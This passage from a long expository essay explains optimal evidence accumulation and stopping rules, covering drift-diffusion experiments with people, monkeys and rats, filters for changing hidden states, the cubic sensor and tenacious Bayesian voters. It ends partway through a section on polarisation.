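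A fixed threshold is the best policy if the observer knows σ and each unit of time carries the same penalty c. Future evidence is then equally reliable at every moment, so the benefit of watching for longer depends only on the current belief. An observer who is 80% sure after one second faces the same choice as one who is 80% sure after ten, so the best threshold does not depend on time. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem in 1947.

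To find the best A, let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. The observer maximises 1/(1 + e^(−A)) − c(2A/σ²) tanh(A/2), and setting the derivative to zero gives

sinh A + A = σ²/(4c).

With σ = 1, a 90% threshold is best if each unit of time reduces the reward by about 3.8% of the value of a correct answer. If the dots are harder to judge, with σ = 0.5, and the time penalty is the same, the best threshold falls to 69%. Waiting for 90% would then take 14 units of time on average and reduce the reward by more than half the value of a correct answer, which is worse than guessing immediately.

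### When the difficulty is unknown

In most experiments the coherence varies from trial to trial without announcement. The observer can follow x but does not know σ, so the elapsed time becomes evidence about σ. If every strength of motion seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the dots are moving right is N(x/√t), with N as in the election formula. When x = 1, this probability is 98% after a quarter of a second, 84% after one second and 69% after four. If the observer knew that σ was 2, the same x would give 88% at any time.

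An observer who is still undecided after a long wait should suspect that the trial is hard, and hard trials justify a lower threshold. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved a similar result for someone who chooses between two items without knowing how much better one is than the other. The person starts from a normally distributed prior and receives a noisy signal about the value of each item, and each unit of time spent deciding reduces the payoff by a fixed amount. The person does best to stop when the difference between the two estimated values exceeds a threshold that falls steadily to zero.

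Suppose the signals still favour neither item after a long time. A person who is sure that one item is better by a known amount will attribute this to chance and in effect start again, so the threshold stays where it was. But if they don't know how much the items differ, they will conclude that the two are probably about equally good and that further thought is hardly worthwhile.

Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons for the falling threshold. New evidence changes a belief less once much evidence has been gathered, and a long delay suggests that little is at stake. In the dots task, a correct answer usually earns the same reward at every coherence, so only the first reason applies. For this case, they cite a 1962 result by John Bather in which the threshold on x also falls to zero, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t instead of the 1/t that applies when the difference in value is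 unknown.

The relation between speed and accuracy can reveal a falling threshold. For a given problem, slow answers are as accurate as quick ones if the threshold is fixed, but less accurate if it falls, and many experiments have found that slow answers are less accurate. A falling threshold would also shorten the longest decisions, as needed to correct the calculated times in the table. When Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed data from a choice experiment, an approximation to their best threshold described more of the subjects than either a constant threshold or one that falls exponentially. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) extends the comparison to board game moves made outside the laboratory, and likewise favours models in which the player is uncertain about the value of the options.

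This support has limits. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* that errors can be slower or faster than correct answers, depending on the experiment, and a falling threshold explains only slow errors. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost of time can vary in any way over a trial, the theory of optimal stopping can fit almost any pattern of choices and decision times. The theory can therefore be tested only if there is an independent reason to think that the cost is constant.

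### Evidence weighted by its reliability

Reliability can also change within a single trial. An observer using the varying-rate filter from the election campaign example would weight each moment's evidence by the rate at that moment. *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people do this, using moving stars instead of flat dots.

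Seven people sat strapped to a moving platform in front of a large screen. In each trial the motion was forwards, angled between 0.7 and 16 degrees to the left or right. People felt the platform move, saw a field of stars stream past as if they were moving, or both, and pressed a button to report left or right as soon as they were ready. The coherence of the stars was 25%, 37% or 70% and stayed the same throughout a trial. Three of them returned about two years later for a version with six coherences.

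The speed changed within a trial, following a bell curve that lasted up to two seconds and peaked after about one. Drugowitsch and colleagues assume that the sensitivity of the eyes is proportional to the speed, and that of the balance organs in the inner ear to the acceleration. Information grows with the square of the sensitivity. Given the speeds they report, the first half-second contains only about 1% of the visual information, and the 0.4 seconds around the peak contain two thirds of it. Somebody who watched for the full two seconds and weighted every moment equally would lose nearly half of the visual information.

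Their model keeps the election filter's running totals M and V, but replaces the information-flow rate with sensitivity and adds a threshold. It explained more than 95% of the variation in eight of the ten data sets. A version with the same number of parameters but no weighting over time fitted worse, by far more than the hundredfold difference in likelihood that they count as decisive.

Subjects also combined the two senses as the filter requires. Their squared sensitivity with both cues matched the sum of their squared sensitivities with each cue alone, which is the rule for merging independent sources. When the stars carried no useful information, subjects relied on the movement of the platform and performed as well as they did without the stars.

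At 70% coherence, six of the seven subjects were less accurate with both cues than with the stars alone. The platform gave them useful information early, so they answered sooner and collected less evidence from the stars. A conventional analysis, which considers only accuracy, would have suggested that they combined the cues badly. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) later showed, in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, that the subjects' balance between speed and accuracy gave them close to the best possible reward per unit of time.

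The experiment supports the filter with a known schedule of rates. Every movement had the same speed profile, and subjects trained for one or two weeks before data collection, so they had plenty of time to learn when the evidence was good. The model assumes that they knew their own sensitivities. The exact shape of the weighting is less certain than its existence, because a version that weighted both senses by speed did clearly worse overall but not for every subject.

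### Why early evidence counts more

If the rate is constant, the filter gives evidence the same weight whenever it arrives. In *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) found that monkeys watching the dots do not seem to weight evidence equally over time, and that a stopping threshold accounts for this.

Two monkeys watched dots for a random duration between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds, averaging 330, and could answer only after a signal. For an observer who used all the evidence, accuracy would depend on σ²t, so doubling the viewing time should lower the coherence needed for a given accuracy by 29%. Over more than 100,000 trials, the monkeys improved at about this rate for roughly 420 milliseconds and then gained much less from further viewing.

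One explanation is that the monkeys' memory leaks, so early evidence fades as new evidence arrives. Late evidence should then have more influence on the choice. Another is that they commit to an answer when the evidence reaches a threshold and ignore the rest of the display, in which case early evidence should have more influence.

To tell the two explanations apart, Kiani and colleagues raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points for 200 milliseconds at a random moment in each of 18,017 trials. These pulses shifted one monkey's choices more when they came early than when they came late. The decline in their effect was only about twice its standard error, but the accuracy data supported the same conclusion. Both explanations could reproduce the general shape of the accuracy data, but a model with a threshold fitted them better by a factor of about 8 × 10¹². Recordings from neurons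 in the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area involved in planning eye movements, were also consistent with a threshold.

An experimenter who averages over many trials will therefore find a preference for early evidence, even if the animal weighted all the evidence equally until it decided. This is different from giving first impressions too much weight, although it would be hard to tell the two apart using only the animal's choices.

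Committing early was still a mistake by the filter's standard, because the monkeys had to wait for the signal anyway and could have used more evidence without taking longer. They may have been saving effort. Only about a quarter of trials lasted longer than 420 milliseconds, so committing early could seldom do much harm.

### More noise and more confidence

So far the variance of the noise has stayed the same. Now suppose it doubles without the observer noticing, so the observer keeps using the old filter, with the threshold set for 90% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 1/(1 + e^(−A/2)), which is 75%, and the mean time falls from 3.5/σ² to 2.2/σ², but the observer still feels 90% sure. The larger fluctuations carry the evidence to the threshold faster, and the observer mistakes them for a strong signal. An observer who knew about the extra noise would need 7.0/σ² to reach 90% accuracy.

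An ideal observer would not make this error, because the fluctuations themselves reveal the size of the noise. Cut one second of observation into n equal steps and add up the squares of the changes. The signal moves the process by an amount proportional to 1/n in each step, so its contribution to the sum shrinks to nothing as n grows. If the noise has variance ν² per second, each squared change is ν²/n on average, and the total is ν² with a typical relative error of √(2/n). Brownian noise fluctuates at every scale, so n can be as large as one likes. The observer can then work out ν exactly after an interval of any length, long before knowing the direction of the signal. (An unknown σ is harder, since it affects only the drift and takes as long to learn as the direction does.)

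Real displays have a limited number of frames. At 75 frames per second, with one independent reading per frame, the error in an observer's estimate of ν² would be about 37% after a fifth of a second and 16% after a full second. The observer could miss a small change in the noise but should notice a large one.

In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) changed the noise without changing the average signal. In half of the trials, the coherence stayed constant. In the other half, which they call high volatility, the computer drew a new coherence for every frame from a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points. When the mean was 12.8%, the dots in some frames tended to move the wrong way. Recordings from motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys indicated that the change made the difference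 between neurons preferring opposite directions more variable, especially when the motion was weak, but hardly altered its average. The experimenters did not tell the human subjects that there were two kinds of trial.

Three people completed 6,631 trials and one monkey completed 14,137, answering whenever they were ready. All four responded faster to the volatile dots, mainly when the motion was weak. Their accuracy fell so little that the drop was statistically reliable only after Zylberberg and colleagues pooled all the experiments.

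The experiments measured confidence in two ways. A second monkey made 65,751 decisions. In half of them, it could skip the choice and take a sure reward of about 55% of the juice it would get for a correct answer. It turned down the sure reward more often after volatile dots, which implies greater confidence. The three people watched the dots for 200 milliseconds and then rated how sure they were. They were also more confident after volatile dots. In both cases the effect was strongest for weak motion, where volatility raised confidence without improving accuracy.

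A single model with a threshold reproduced the choices, response times and confidence. It let the noise differ between the two kinds of trial but used the same thresholds for both, and the same conversion of evidence and elapsed time into confidence. The subjects behaved as if every trial had the same mixture of noise. A model in which the monkey knew which kind of trial it was watching fitted the monkey's bets much worse. Another version let the monkey learn the volatility during the trial, but the best fit gave this knowledge a weight of only 1% after a full second.

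The motion on the screen contained enough information for a statistical classifier, given one ordinary and one volatile trial, to pick out the volatile one about 90% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that judging the reliability of the evidence is itself a decision that takes time and effort, and that it may not be worthwhile when trials are brief and unpredictable. They compare their subjects to investors who mistake a large price swing for a change in a company's value.

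They also note that faster answers alone do not prove an error. In a simplified version of the task, they calculate that an observer who recognised the volatile trials should raise the threshold for them, but would still respond to weak motion slightly faster. The extra confidence is stronger evidence of a misspecified model, since such an observer would be less confident at any given level of evidence.

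This result is hard to reconcile with Bitzer and Kiebel's conclusion that the brain estimates the reliability of each display within a few hundred milliseconds. In the monkey data they analyse, neural activity built up faster at higher coherence and reached the same final level in every trial. They show that a drift-diffusion model can match this pattern only if the weight on the evidence depends on the coherence. But their model assumes that measurements of the dots have the same average size at every coherence and differ only in noise, so faster build-up has to come from heavier weighting. In the recordings by Zylberberg and colleagues, the average neural signal grew with the coherence. Stronger motion would then speed up the build-up without any estimate of reliability.

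Differences between the tasks may explain why subjects succeeded on the moving platform but failed with the volatile dots. Those on the platform faced the same speed profile in every trial and, as Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest, could judge the coherence of the stars during the slow start of each movement. The volatile dots came without warning, and their average motion looked just like that of the ordinary dots. People may be able to follow a learned schedule of reliability but be poor at inferring an unfamiliar level of noise from the fluctuations. The evidence for this weakness comes from three people and two monkeys, and Zylberberg and colleagues expect that subjects could learn to recognise the volatile trials with training.

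### Fitting models with a varying rate

A rate that varies within a trial also makes these models harder to fit. In the election model, only the total information before the vote mattered. When people can stop when they like, its timing also matters, because a strong signal at the start ends some trials before a later signal can arrive.

Drift that changes during a decision is a common problem in research on attention. Suppose somebody chooses between two snacks, which they have rated 6 and 5, while a camera tracks their eyes. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, the drift towards the first snack while they look at it is proportional to 6 − 5η, where η is a discount for the item they are not looking at. While they look at the other snack, the drift is proportional to 6η − 5. With η = 0.3, these values are 4.5 and −3.2, and the drift switches between them each time the eyes move. Computing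 the exact likelihood requires a separate calculation for every decision, and fitting the model can take days or weeks. Many researchers have therefore replaced the changing drift with its average over the trial, because the likelihood has a simple formula when the drift is constant.

Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that this shortcut of averaging the drift over time can give wrong estimates however much data one collects. In their example, the evidence drifts upwards at rate μ until a known time T and then has no drift, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold b. The estimate of μ based on the average drift always converges to a value above the true one.

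The shortcut ignores that the evidence stayed below the threshold until the response. A late response means that the evidence did not reach the threshold before T, which suggests that the early drift was weak. The averaged formula calculates the likelihood of a late response as if the evidence could have crossed the threshold earlier and come back, so it overestimates μ.

The averaged formula does not define proper probabilities. With μ = 2, b = 1 and T = 0.5, it gives a 113% probability of a response after T, while the true probability is 37%. In simulations of the full attention model, Liu and colleagues found that the shortcut gave consistently wrong estimates of the effect of attention and could lead to false conclusions in hypothesis tests. They do not claim that every earlier finding based on it is wrong, and they have developed a faster exact method. Averaging the reliability over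 each trial could cause the same errors when fitting an experiment in which reliability changes.

Other recent work, by Shvartsman and colleagues, changes what the observer has to infer. It adds a second stimulus, the context, which can determine the right response to the first. The observer might, for example, press one button if two symbols match and another if they differ. If an observer is 90% sure that the first symbol is an A and 80% sure that the second is too, the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Even certainty about the second symbol would raise this only to 90%, so an observer with a 95% threshold would have to learn or remember more about the first. The filter is still tractable because it tracks the probabilities of only four combinations. With one set of parameters, the model reproduces the broad patterns of behaviour in several tasks that psychologists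 usually model separately, though the comparison is only qualitative.

In *Optimal Stopping for a Diffusion with Unobserved Bernoulli Drift*, Gaitsgori and Karatzas (2026) study a problem in which the direction of motion is hidden but the person doesn't have to report it. A quantity drifts up or down at rate 1, with Brownian noise. The person wants to stop it close to zero and is penalised for every unit of time that passes. The final penalty depends on where the quantity stops, so the hidden drift matters only because it predicts where the quantity will go next. With an even prior, the best estimate of the drift is tanh(y), where y is the change in the quantity so far. After a rise of 1, for example, the estimated drift is 0.76. Under suitable conditions on the penalty, for each starting point the person should either stop at once or continue until the quantity leaves a single bounded interval.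 The direction stays the same, whereas it reverses at random times in the version of the dots task that Barendregt, Josić and Kilpatrick (2019) analyse in *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations*.

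## A correct answer that changes without warning

In every case so far, X has kept a single value. Some of the evidence may be weak or dishonest, but all of it concerns the same fact, so an early report counts as much as an equally reliable late one. When the correct answer can change, the early report counts for less. A reader who decided in March that one of two newspapers was more accurate has less reason to think so in December, even if nothing has contradicted the decision.

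In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) worked out the best way to weigh evidence when the correct answer can change without warning, and tested whether people weigh it that way. In their main task, a screen showed two triangles side by side. On each trial, one triangle produced a star at a random position around it, and participants had to say which triangle it was. A star far to the left almost certainly came from the left triangle, while a star near the middle was weak evidence. Between trials, the source switched to the other triangle with a fixed probability H, called the hazard rate, which participants were not told.

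### Doubt first, then new evidence

Let p be the observer's probability, after the latest star, that the left triangle produced it. The left triangle will also produce the next star if it was the source and stays, or if the right one was the source and a switch occurs. Before the next star appears, the probability is therefore

p′ = (1 − H)p + H(1 − p).

Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds p′/(1 − p′) by the likelihood ratio of the new star. On the log-odds scale, L changes in two steps. The observer first replaces L by

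ψ(L) = ln[((1 − H)e^L + H) / (He^L + 1 − H)]

and then adds the logarithm of the star's likelihood ratio.

If H = 0, ψ(L) equals L and the evidence adds up, as it did for the traveller. If H = 0.5, ψ(L) is zero and earlier stars are worthless. For H between 0 and 0.5, ψ(L) is closer to zero than L is. A weak belief shrinks to about (1 − 2H)L, so it loses a fixed fraction at each step. A strong belief is limited to ln((1 − H)/H) in size, because even an observer who was certain about the last star must allow for the probability H that the source has switched since.

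| Belief after the last star | Carried over if H = 0.01 | If H = 0.1 | If H = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.8% | 58% | 54% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 82% | 66% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |

With H = 0.1, the ceiling is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the observer never carries over more than 90% confidence. This limit helps after a switch. If each star favours one triangle by 3 to 1 and ten in a row favour the left, an observer who only adds up evidence has odds of 59,049 to 1 and needs eleven stars for the right to change their mind. An observer who allows for switches has odds of about 18 to 1. One contrary star lowers their belief in the left triangle from 95% to 67%, and a second lowers it to 37%.

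### Forgetting at the right speed

For a continuous flow of news, let the correct answer switch λ times per unit of time on average. The belief π that X is currently 1 then follows

dπ = λ(1 − 2π)dt + σπ(1 − π)dW,

which is the traveller's equation with an added pull towards one half. In log-odds, the pull is −2λ sinh(L)dt, where sinh(L) = (e^L − e^−L)/2. It is weak near zero and grows exponentially with confidence.

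This pull makes part of the change in belief predictable, whereas the traveller could never forecast the direction of their own next change of mind. The two cases are consistent because π(t) is now the probability that a given option is correct at time t, and the correct option can change over time. The observer's probability that the option will be correct at one fixed future time still changes only when observations differ from what the observer expected.

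How fast to forget depends on how often the answer changes. Take σ = 1 with time in hours, as for the traveller, and let the better route switch once every ten hours on average. In the long run, the equation gives the best possible observer an accuracy of about 75%. Someone who never forgets would drift towards 50%, because most of their accumulated evidence is about which route was better at earlier times. If the better route never changes, an observer who still allows for a switch every ten hours levels off at 88%, while one who forgets nothing reaches 99% after about 22 hours. Old evidence loses value only because the answer may have switched, so forgetting it when X is fixed discards useful information.

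Barendregt and colleagues calculated how much accuracy an observer loses by assuming the wrong λ. An observer who assumes too many switches makes more errors because of noise, and one who assumes too few recovers slowly after each switch. A wrong λ reduces accuracy most at an intermediate difficulty, which is the one in this example, because almost any assumption works when the evidence is strong and none works when it is very weak.

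### What people did

Forty-eight people judged blocks of 1,000 stars, with H between 0.05 and 0.95. Glaze and colleagues fitted the rule to each person's choices and left H free, to estimate how often the person seemed to expect a switch. The fitted H rose with the true H in 47 of the 48 people, but by too little, with a median slope of 0.40. If a line with this slope passes through H = 0.5, someone facing H = 0.05 behaves as if it were 0.32, and never carries over more than 68% confidence when up to 95% would be justified. The pattern was almost the same in the last 200 trials of each block, so more practice within a block would probably not have corrected the error. Glaze and colleagues suggest that people may start out expecting neither perfect stability nor constant change.

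Even so, people adjusted in the right direction. When the source had just switched and the new star was weak evidence, they were right 74% of the time in high-H blocks and 50% of the time in low-H blocks. When the source had not switched, they were right 57% of the time in high-H blocks and 81% of the time in low-H blocks.

Thirteen other people did a version with moving dots, in which the direction of motion reversed at random during a trial. They had to report the final direction. It reversed once every ten seconds on average in one session and twice a second in the other. When the motion was weak and the last reversal was less than 300 milliseconds old, they were right only 7% of the time in the slow session, because they usually reported the old direction, and 40% of the time in the fast one. When more time had passed since the last reversal, they were right 84% of the time in the slow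 session and 70% in the fast one. They behaved as if the direction reversed 0.37 times a second in the slow session and 1.13 times in the fast one, when the true rates were 0.1 and 2.

These results show that people forget faster when they expect more change. The evidence that they follow the exact rule is weaker. Glaze and colleagues compared it with two other rules, one with a constant leak but no ceiling and one with a ceiling but no leak. For the triangles, the full rule fitted better than each of the other two rules in 34 of 48 people, but its typical advantage over the ceiling-only rule was tiny, and simulated data showed that the task could hardly distinguish the two. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that, in a larger sample doing a similar task, 76.7% of participants did better than a rule that adds up all the evidence and 87.8% did better than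 one that uses only the latest item, even though human judgement is noisy and the rules are not.

### What rats did

Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, used sounds instead of stars. (This Brody is Carlos, the neuroscientist.) A rat held its nose in a port while speakers on both sides played clicks, about 38 a second on one side and 2 on the other. The two sides swapped rates at random times, once a second on average. After 0.5 to 2 seconds the sound stopped, and the rat earned a drop of water if it chose the side that had the higher rate at the end.

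A rat with perfect hearing should multiply its odds by 38/2 = 19 for each click. But Piet and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments that rats assign about 35% of clicks to the wrong side. Each click should then multiply the odds by only

(0.65 × 38 + 0.35 × 2) / (0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 38) ≈ 1.7.

When single clicks are this unreliable, the best observer forgets more slowly, because averaging out the errors takes a longer stretch of sound. The rats forgot at the same rate as the best observer with their hearing, and more slowly than the best observer who hears perfectly. The best accuracy for such an observer is about 77%. Using the ideal forgetting rate for its own level of noise would have raised each rat's accuracy by less than 1%.

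Piet and colleagues also moved four rats from an environment with a switch every two seconds to one without switches, and then back. The rats forgot less without switches and forgot faster again once the switches returned. Only one rat did enough trials to follow the change closely, and it took until the fourth block of 7,500 trials to adjust.

That may explain part of the difference between rats and people, since the people had only 1,000 trials with each H. Piet and colleagues also suggest that Glaze's analysis underestimated the effect of sensory noise. Such noise calls for slower forgetting, so it could explain why people treated a rate of 2 as 1.13, but not why they treated a rate of 0.1 as 0.37. The rat experiment doesn't show whether rats have the ceiling, because for the clicks it used, a constant leak without a ceiling is right 77.15% of the time and the exact rule 77.34%.

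### Why a few running numbers can be enough

After 100 stars, the source has about 10³⁰ possible histories, since it may have been either triangle each time. But the observer needs just one running number. What happens next depends only on the current source, so after each star the observer can merge all the histories that end at the same triangle.

Wonham's 1965 filter does the same in continuous time for any finite set of values. It tracks k − 1 numbers for k possible values, however long the history. *POMDPs in Continuous Time and Discrete Spaces* (Alt, Schultheis and Koeppl, 2020) gives the general equation, in which each option's probability changes with surprises, as the traveller's did, and with the expected flow of probability between options. Two people who hear the same reports in a different order can now justifiably end up with different beliefs.

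The filter also takes the same form however the observations depend on X. *Robust Filtering and Propagation of Uncertainty in Hidden Markov Models* (2020) points out that any function of a variable with finitely many values can be written as a linear one. An instrument that reported the cube of X would only attach different numbers to the same options.

If X can take any value, it usually needs a whole probability curve. The famous exception is the linear system with normally distributed noise, which Kalman and Bucy (1961) solved in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*. The simplest example is a quantity that wanders like a Brownian motion of size s while the observer sees dξ = σX dt + dB. The belief is always a normal curve, so the observer needs only its centre X̂ and its variance P:

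dX̂ = σP(dξ − σX̂ dt), dP/dt = s² − σ²P².

If support for a policy wanders by about one point a day, and a day's reports reveal it with an error of two points, the variance of the estimate settles at 1 × 2 = 2, an error of about 1.4 points. A report then loses half its weight after about 1.4 days. Here too it is best to discount old reports, but at a steady rate that does not depend on what the reports contain. The equation for the variance P does not involve the observations ξ, so an engineer can solve it before any arrive. Kalman and Bucy showed that the solution to this equation determines the entire filter.

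The curve stays normal because its logarithm is quadratic in x, and each report adds another quadratic, σxd − ½σ²x²Δ, to that logarithm. The random movement of X widens the curve but keeps it normal.

### The cubic sensor

If the instrument responds to the cube of the wandering quantity X, then dξ = X³dt + dB, and each report d, covering a time Δ, adds x³d − ½x⁶Δ to the logarithm of the curve. If X stayed still, the total of the reports and the elapsed time would be enough to calculate the curve, as they were for the traveller. But X moves, which blurs the curve, and the blurred curve is no longer the exponential of a polynomial in x³ and x⁶. Each later report multiplies the curve and each later movement blurs it again, producing ever more varied shapes.

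Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann (1983) proved, in *Non existence of finite-dimensional filters for conditional statistics of the cubic sensor*, that no finite list of running numbers that changes smoothly with the observations can exactly give the average of X, the probability that X is positive, or the expected value of any other function of X, except constants and possibly functions that grow extremely fast.

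The proof treats blurring and reading as two operations on the curve. Their order matters, and the difference between the two orders is itself an operation that a filter must imitate. This new operation can be combined with the old ones in the same way. In the linear case the process stops after four operations. For the cubic sensor it generates every operation built from differentiation and multiplication by x. Hazewinkel and colleagues cite a theorem that a filter storing a finite list of numbers cannot imitate all of these unless it does nothing.

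They found the same endless set of operations for an instrument that reads X plus any non-zero multiple of X³, so a slight departure from linearity is enough to create the obstacle. Campillo and Corso (2026), in *A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes*, describe a general result by Mireille Chaleyat-Maurel and Dominique Michel that small exact filters should not be expected for typical nonlinear systems. The exceptions are highly structured, such as the signal constructed in *A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density* (2009), which has a small exact filter with cubic observations. Few real signals would behave like this one. Its drift depends on the observations and pulls X back exactly as fast as random movement spreads it, so the movement never changes the shape of the curve.

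### When the switching rate is unknown as well

The observer of the stars could merge histories only because they knew H. An observer who doesn't know H can't treat a history with two switches the same as one with twenty, even if both end at the left triangle, because twenty switches suggest a higher H and so a greater chance of another switch. This observer must track each combination of the current source and the number of switches so far. After 100 stars there are 200 such combinations, and each further star adds two.

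If H changes, the observer has to track when switches happened as well as how many there were. An observer can keep the list finite by allowing, say, 20 levels of H with known chances of moving between them, which gives 40 combinations of source and level. If the reliability of the stars also varies between 20 levels, there are 800 combinations, and before merging, each new star multiplies the number of histories by 800 instead of 2. If the chances of moving between levels are unknown too, the observer has to count changes again. The bondholder with an unknown but fixed rate had a much easier problem, because the list of possible rates never grew.

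### What approximation costs

A good approximate filter can exist even when no exact small one does. The extended Kalman filter, which engineers use widely, replaces the true curve with a normal one. For the cubic sensor, *Universal Nonlinear Filtering Using Feynman Path Integrals II* (2007) gives its equation for the estimate as dX̂ = 3X̂²P(dξ − X̂³dt), with noise of size 1. An estimate that starts at zero therefore stays there whatever the instrument shows, because the factor X̂² is zero. A more flexible family of curves does better. *Stochastic filtering via L2 projection on mixture manifolds* (2013) reports that an earlier filter of this kind gave excellent results for the cubic sensor, although the paper's own method sometimes failed abruptly on related problems.

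Another option is to store the whole curve on a grid. The path-integral paper uses a spacing of 0.01, so covering the range from −10 to 10 takes about 2,000 numbers. A computer can handle that easily, but with three hidden quantities, the same spacing and range would take about eight billion numbers.

A particle filter replaces the grid with many guesses. At each report it moves every guess at random according to the assumed rules and weights it by how likely the report would be if the guess were right. It then copies the guesses with high weights and drops most of the others. The error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of guesses. A thousand independent guesses estimate a probability near 50% to within about 1.6 points, and cutting that error tenfold takes 100,000. In practice copying makes the guesses resemble each other, which increases the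 error. When there are many hidden quantities, few guesses land near the truth, and the number of guesses required can grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

Forgetting helps here because it also shrinks old errors. With H = 0.1, carrying a belief over to the next star shrinks any error in the log-odds by at least a fifth. The new star doesn't change the error, because it adds the same amount to the correct and mistaken log-odds. If an observer makes an error of up to 0.1 at every step, their log-odds are never off by more than 0.5. If X is fixed, the same small errors can add up without limit. *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) builds on this idea in continuous time.

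### Messages that are hard to interpret

All these filters assume the observer can work out how likely each report is under each answer. Liu (2026) drops this assumption in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. The decision maker knows exactly how a message was produced, as an investor might know a company's accounting procedures, but must work out the message's probabilities from that knowledge. Liu describes the procedure as a computer program that takes the true answer and some random numbers and returns a message. A method for choosing counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the program and the message.

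Liu proves that no tractable method makes the best choice for every such program, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The proof relies on the standard computer science assumption that computers cannot quickly decide whether most of a formula's possible inputs make it true. Two possible messages are enough to make the problem hard, because a program can be written so that the better choice depends on whether most inputs make the formula true.

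The problem stays hard even if the traveller accepts less than the best choice. Suppose the right route is worth 2 to the traveller and the wrong one 1, and both are equally likely to be right at the start. A traveller who always takes the bus is guaranteed at least half the best payoff, and gets at least 75% of it on average. Under the standard assumption P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than half after every message. Under a stronger assumption, no fast method can guarantee more than 75% on average for every program, even if it uses random numbers and may sometimes fail.

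Simulation works when few messages are possible. The traveller can run the program many times for each answer and count how often each message appears. By Liu's formula, about 3,600 runs per answer are enough to get 95% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence when there are two possible messages, and about 500,000 are enough when there are 1,000. The number of runs required grows linearly with the number of possible messages, so the method is impractical for messages as varied as newspaper articles unless the decision maker can group them.

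These are worst-case results about single messages, and Liu stresses that particular sources of information may be easy to handle. The traveller's source is easy because Bayes' rule reduces to a short formula. Someone reading a real article knows only roughly how it was written, and would have to work out or guess the likelihoods that the traveller is given.

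## A voter who is almost certain of the wrong answer

Planted false reports misled the unaware voters in the referendum. A voter can also stay wrong for a long time without any false reports, if they start out confident enough in the wrong option. Brody calls such a person a tenacious Bayesian. In his simulations X is 1, the news contains nothing false and σ = 1, but the voter starts out 99% sure that X is 0. In most of the simulated paths, the voter has hardly changed their mind after two years.

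### How long a strong prior lasts

The log-odds of the truth start at ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, and drift upwards at ½σ², which is 0.5 per unit of time. They therefore take about 9.2 units of time to reach zero, where the voter is undecided. The next table compares this voter with one who starts undecided.

| Units of time | Median belief in the false option | Share of misled voters who now favour the truth | Share of initially undecided voters who do |
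|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.6% | 76% |
| 5 | 89% | 17% | 87% |
| 9.2 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 15 | 5% | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 89% | 99% |

Fewer than 1 misled voter in 100 switches to the right answer at any point in the first two units, even counting those who later switch back.

The time a voter takes to reach even odds is 2/σ² times the logarithm of the prior odds on the wrong answer, so each tenfold increase in those odds adds only 4.6 units of time. A voter who is 99.9% sure of the wrong answer needs 13.8 units, and one who gives the truth a chance of one in a million needs 27.6.

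Brody gives a much longer timescale for learning, 1/(σΔ)², where Δ² is the variance of X under the prior. For a 99% prior, Δ² is 0.0099, so the timescale is about 100 units. This formula extrapolates from the voter's initial rate of learning, but learning speeds up as confidence in the false option weakens. The average variance halves after a little more than 9 units.

Brody applies the idea to Americans who still believed the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. He argues that they may have been reasoning correctly from strongly skewed priors. This defends how they updated their beliefs, but it doesn't explain how they became so sure in the first place.

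Bad luck with honest news is unlikely to explain why a voter is almost certain of the wrong answer. If a voter starts undecided and applies the filter correctly, their odds for the wrong option start at 1 to 1, and the average of those odds over all the news they might hear stays at 1. The probability that the odds ever reach 99 to 1, which means 99% certainty, is therefore at most 1 in 99, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. Voters who read the same newspapers share the same noise, so a whole group may be unlucky together, but the chance of this is still at most about 1% for each group.

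Brody suggests that strong priors come from clusters of people who follow similar sources. He compares them to people in a crowd told to lie down parallel to their neighbours, who form many patches facing different ways because nobody can see the whole field. Counting the same evidence more than once would produce such priors. Suppose ten friends all favour one option and each is right 60% of the time. If they made up their minds independently, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, and the voter should be 98% sure. If nine of them copied the tenth, the voter should be 60% sure. A voter who mistakes copies for independent opinions therefore gets a strong prior from almost no evidence, because their model of the information is wrong.

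### Two voters with opposed convictions

To study polarisation, Brody simulates two voters who choose among five options, numbered 1 to 5. The first gives 96% to option 2 and the second gives 96% to option 3, and both give 1% to each of the others. The truth is option 4. Both voters hear the same news. He measures their disagreement by

δ = (2/π) arccos(√(p₁q₁) + … + √(p₅q₅)),

where p and q are the two voters' probabilities. The measure is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if neither gives any probability to an option that the other considers possible. Here it starts at 0.855.

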